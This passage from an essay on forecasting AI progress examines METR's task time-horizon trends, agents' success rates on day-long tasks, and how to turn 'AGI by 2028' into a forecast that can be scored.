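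The 30-minute starting point is an estimate of reliable work, but the seven-month doubling time describes tasks that models complete half the time. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours and 20 minutes. At that doubling time, the horizon would reach a full day in about four months. The essay's date is as late as 2028 only because it starts from a stricter standard, and the essay never specifies what success rate "reliably" means. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, implies about 87% success on 30-minute tasks, so Grady and Sonya Huang may have had a similar rate in mind.

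Borrowing the growth rate is easier to defend. METR says its trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, a stricter standard delays every milestone by a fixed period but does not slow the growth.

The forecast also depends on the trend continuing. This extrapolation starts at 30 minutes, the point at which Fithian found that longer tasks begin to get steadily harder for AI, so the older trend could have overstated later growth. Growth at 50% success has since been faster than the essay assumed, but nobody has seen it continue through the 12 or 18 further doublings that the later dates require.

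Very long tasks might be easier than the trend implies. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people can divide a month-long project but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. A team of agents that can each handle 80-hour tasks might then manage projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. The curve could plausibly bend in either direction, so the dates for a year and a century of work deserve little confidence.

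Finally, METR's trend comes mostly from software, whereas the essay's main example is recruitment. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some kind of work is 100 times shorter than in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. It would then reach a full day two years later than software if both horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four years later if they double every seven months.

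### Can agents do a full day's work yet?

Agents almost immediately reached a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take people a full day. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had that success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Progress is less advanced at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, which would last until October 2026 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or February 2027 if it doubles every seven. The panel expected it to take longer, with median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. But its members had also expected the horizon to reach only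 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview was already in that range before the survey closed.

The figures are much lower for work that companies actually give their agents. OpenAI published data on its staff's use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Naam estimates the horizon at 80% success to be about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

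| Success rate | Tasks | Reported result | Full day reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | METR's checkable tasks | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | Yes, in February 2026 |
| 80% | METR's checkable tasks | 3 h 6 min (May 2026) | Not by May |
| 80% | Staff's own work at OpenAI | 16 minutes | No |
| 80% | Staff's own work at Google | 9 minutes | No |

Depending on the definition and the growth rate, Sequoia's forecast of a full day by 2028 came true two years early, is roughly on schedule, or is running late. A 16-minute horizon must double 4.9 times to reach eight hours. Counting from October 2026, it would get there in spring 2028 at the faster rate and in August 2029 at the slower one. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, which favours the later date.

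But Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam used models' scores on a general capabilities index to estimate that METR would have measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. METR later measured a horizon of about that length at 50% success, on harder tasks, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Even a true benchmark figure of only three hours would be 11 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

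### Writing a forecast that can be scored

Even a careful forecast can leave out a detail that later determines whether it was right, such as which version of a test it refers to. In January 2026, Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to the first forecast, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then. The old tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a problem Cotra had foreseen in March, so nobody can now say which forecast was better.

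"AGI by 2028" leaves out much more. It does not even fix the date, since "by 2028" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in that year. A forecast that someone can score needs at least six parts:

| Part | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| System | A single product on general sale, in the harness its developer supplies, with no human help |
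| Task set | 500 unpublished tasks drawn at random from 50 computer-based occupations, each taking a professional about eight hours |
| Success rate | Graders accept at least 80% of the results on the first attempt |
| Comparison group | People with five years' experience in each occupation, who do the same tasks with the same files |
| Date | The system is on sale by 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | A named evaluator with no financial interest in the result, using graders who don't know who did the work |

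Put together, "AGI by 2028" becomes:

> By 31 December 2028, a single AI product on general sale will be able to attempt 500 unpublished eight-hour tasks from 50 computer-based occupations, in its standard harness and without human help, and meet the following standard. Graders must accept at least 80% of its results, and at least as large a share as they accept from professionals with five years' experience. The named evaluator will test products on sale by that date and publish the results by 30 June 2029.

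The comparison with professionals is included because an 80% acceptance rate means little on its own. If the tasks are easy, graders might accept 95% of the professionals' work, and a system at 80% would be clearly worse. If graders are as strict as the software maintainers who accepted only 68% of other people's changes, 80% would be well above human level. The forecaster could have a few professionals try the tasks, then adjust the threshold before publishing.

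The choice of judge matters because the judge decides what counts as acceptable work. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company that would profit from meeting it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. A panel vote, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, avoids that conflict of interest, but it can be slow, and the panelists may disagree about the evidence. The institute's announcement also shows how easily a definition can change within one document. Its main text sets the standard at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", which is a higher standard.

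This version of "AGI by 2028" tests neither physical work nor lasting learning, so someone who thinks AGI requires either would need a different version. Forecasters also need to give a probability, which can be graded with a common measure called the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives 70%, another gives 20%, and no product passes, the first scores 0.7², or 0.49, and the second scores 0.2², or 0.04. One result could be luck, so forecasters also need questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether a system will pass the same test with one-hour tasks by the end of 2027.

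If the two forecasters instead give the same probability, but one says AGI will arrive in 2028 and the other says 2045, they can stop arguing about how fast AI will improve over the next two years. They may still disagree about what will happen after 2028, and they can find out by writing the next question for 2035.
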